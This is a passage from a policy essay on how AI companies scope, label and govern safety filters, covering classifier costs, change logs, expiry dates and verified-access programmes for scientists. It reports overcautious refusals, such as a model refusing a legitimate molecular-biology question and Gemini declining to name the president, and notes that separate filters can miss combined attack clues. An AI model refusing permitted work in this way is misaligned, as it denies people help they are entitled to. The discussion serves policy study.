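Anthropic does part of this for Fable 5.1, which it released in September 2026. In the company's tests on most benchmarks, Opus 4.8 completed the cybersecurity tasks that the filters blocked, and Opus 5 completed the blocked biology tasks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* also gives separate figures for the two subjects. In cybersecurity, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. But part of that reduction came from a decision to allow searches for software vulnerabilities.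 A good error report would separate such rule changes from improvements in accuracy.

Separation would make a bigger difference on Amazon Bedrock, where a business writes one message for all blocked requests. With separate messages, an airline's chatbot could tell a passenger that it discusses only its own flights. An auditor could then sort the refusals by rule instead of guessing which were mistakes.

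The main drawback is cost. In the Google comparison of ways to check comments against four policies, separate prompts with worked examples cost about 49% more than one combined prompt. If each of fourteen classifiers uses 5% as much computing power as the main model, running them all on every request adds 70% to the computing power needed. If a first classifier that uses 1% screens every request and passes a tenth of them to the fourteen, the addition falls to 1% + 0.1 × 70%, or 8%. The fourteen can run at the same time, so with enough computers the delay depends mainly on the slowest one.

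Separate filters can also miss combined evidence. Suppose that one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and that attackers are 20 times as likely as other people to disguise a request and 20 times as likely to ask about a certain toxin. Either clue alone raises the chance of an attack to about 0.2%. If the clues are independent, both together raise it to about 4%. If each filter checked for only one clue and blocked requests with more than a 1% chance of being an attack, both would let a request with both clues through unless they shared their findings.

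A company can share some evidence between filters and still make a separate decision for each. Signs of a jailbreak are relevant to both the weapons and cybersecurity filters, because both protect the public from deliberate attacks, but not to whether a user may name a competitor.

Separation doesn't help if the label is misleading or incomplete. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new developer accounts from editing Claude's earlier context while keeping the transcript of its thinking. People had used such edits to extract that thinking for distillation. Like the company's other limits on distillation, this one serves both safety and sales, and an accurate label would mention both.

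### Notices, change logs and expiry dates

A visible notice, like the one that replaced Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development, lets users take a request elsewhere. It can also explain why a filter has become stricter, though the request still goes unanswered. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a test in which Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham, asked several models how saponin and DNase remove human DNA from clinical samples. Removing it makes the DNA of any microbes present easier to read. Claude Opus 5 answered, but the newer Opus 5.5 refused, with a notice explaining that it was more capable and had "stronger safeguards as a result".

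Appeals suit account bans better than single refusals, because few people will wait a day for a ruling on one question. For single refusals, a button to report a mistake is more practical, provided the company uses the reports to improve the filter. The company could also publish how many complaints it upheld.

A public change log would list the date of each change, the old and new wording, the reason and the expected effect on wrong blocks. If the changelog in Fable 5's revised system card had kept the old wording, readers could have found the original description of the hidden limits there instead of relying on other people's quotations. An important change can be easy to miss among many small ones, so developers should note in each entry whether the filter's purpose has changed.

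Expiry dates make a company justify keeping a temporary rule, so critics don't have to campaign for its removal. The High Court set a provisional two-year limit on the blocking orders that protected Cartier's trade marks. If Google's restrictions on answers about American elections had expired a month after the November 2024 vote, Google would have had to renew them publicly to keep them in place in March 2025, when Gemini sometimes still refused to name the president.

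However, renewal can become routine. The US Congress set parts of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent and repeatedly extended others until 2020. Automatic expiry would also be dangerous for a weapons filter, because one missed deadline could switch it off. A fixed review date is safer for a lasting danger, with the filter staying on in the meantime.

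### Verified access for people with a legitimate need

A verified-access programme keeps the filter for the general public but relaxes it for people who can show a legitimate need. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs life scientists who want to use that model to the Life Sciences Verification Program and security teams to the Cyber Verification Program. The life sciences programme relaxes the limits on professional research and development and leaves all other safeguards in place.

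Anthropic introduced this access in stages. Its *Rare disease research grants*, which took applications until 2 August 2026, said projects affected by the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) then announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but biology and chemistry researchers could still use only the less capable Opus models. In September the company enrolled the first participants in the life sciences programme, in partnership with the US government. At that point only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

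OpenAI's similar scheme, *Trusted access for biology research*, requires a verifiable identity, an organisational affiliation and authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. The research must also fit the institution's mission. These checks make it harder for an impostor to get access, but they exclude independent researchers and may exclude small firms moving into biology from another field.

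Quick would probably meet most of these requirements, but in September a British university could not have used Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic limited it to US organisations. Models that anyone can download did answer the question. Quick graded the best answers from two of them, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85%, and Opus 5's answer at 75%. According to bede.im, DeepSeek's complete answer cost five cents, twice as much as Opus 5.5's refusal. This was only one question, and Quick both wrote it and graded the answers. Still, the block gave no protection in this case because better answers were available elsewhere.

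Scientists without access may lose a lot. Anthropic reported that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed across 12 targets attached to their target, compared with a typical 10–15%. At those rates, a laboratory without access would have to test three to five times as many designs to get the same number of successes. Anthropic did not apply the public limits to its own research. *Claude accelerates protein design* reports work with Mythos and Opus models, and acknowledges that life science research was still blocked in the company's most capable model. Anthropic can supervise its own staff more closely than outsiders, but it also gains a head start in the field.

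Vetting doesn't prevent misuse by a dishonest employee or someone who steals an approved account. Partly for that reason, Mythos users must by default accept 30 days of data storage for safety monitoring. Until the customer-controlled system is ready, eligible members of the cybersecurity programme can keep existing zero-retention agreements, but Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists. The application files also need purpose limits, because they record who works on dangerous subjects.

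### The case for flexible scope

If a company had to keep a filter to its original purpose, the filter could miss new dangers. OpenAI's moderation service had no category for advice on breaking the law until 2024, and freezing its purpose would have preserved that gap. By 2026, Anthropic had found that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. It also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably had active programmes to develop biological and chemical weapons. A company that learns of a new method of attack may need to block it the same day, before any consultation.

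Flexibility can also benefit users. Anthropic could let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities because it was free to revise its rules, and a slow approval process would have delayed that change too. The original purpose is also not always worth preserving. Kornweitz argues that dominant interests decide what counts as a system's purpose, so holding a filter to that purpose may keep leaving out people the designers overlooked.

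Safety and commercial purposes are also sometimes hard to separate, as with the limits on distillation. A company required to present such a rule as serving only one of these purposes would have to misdescribe it, and banning every rule that makes money would remove some useful protections.

These are good reasons to let a filter's coverage change, and all of the remedies allow it. A company can add a newly dangerous toxin to a weapons filter overnight and record the change in its log. If an emergency requires a new purpose, the company can act immediately, label the rule as temporary and justify it within, say, 90 days.

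When a rule serves both public safety and the company's commercial interests, a reasonable test is whether the public danger alone would justify the rule at its current threshold. If it would, the company can keep the rule and disclose that it also benefits. Otherwise, it should present the rule as commercial. Outsiders may still disagree about how serious the danger is, as they do about Fable 5's limits on AI development.

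### Questions for a proposed addition

Suppose a chatbot has filters for weapons and self-harm. Three weeks before a national election, it gives some users the wrong polling date. The company proposes to redirect all election questions to the official voting website. Before adding the rule, it could ask:

1. Whom would the rule protect, and from what? It would protect voters from missing the election, and the company from bad publicity.
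2. Does an existing purpose cover it? No, so the company should announce a new purpose instead of calling the rule "safety".
3. Is the rule broader than the danger? Yes. The danger comes from wrong answers about when, where and how to vote, so the company should leave out questions about candidates.
4. How bad is a miss compared with a wrong block? A redirect wastes a few seconds, but a wrong date could cost someone their vote. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the filter should redirect requests with more than a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2%, of producing a harmful answer.
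5. What will users see? They should see a notice that names the election rule and links to the voting website.
6. Who may use the flags? Nobody needs them after the redirect, so the company should delete them. Political campaigns might want a record of who asked about voting.
7. How can outsiders check for mistakes? The company should publish the share of unrelated questions that the filter redirected, broken down by language, because Copilot's election refusals varied widely between languages.
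8. When does the rule end? It should expire when the polls close, unless the company publicly justifies an extension.
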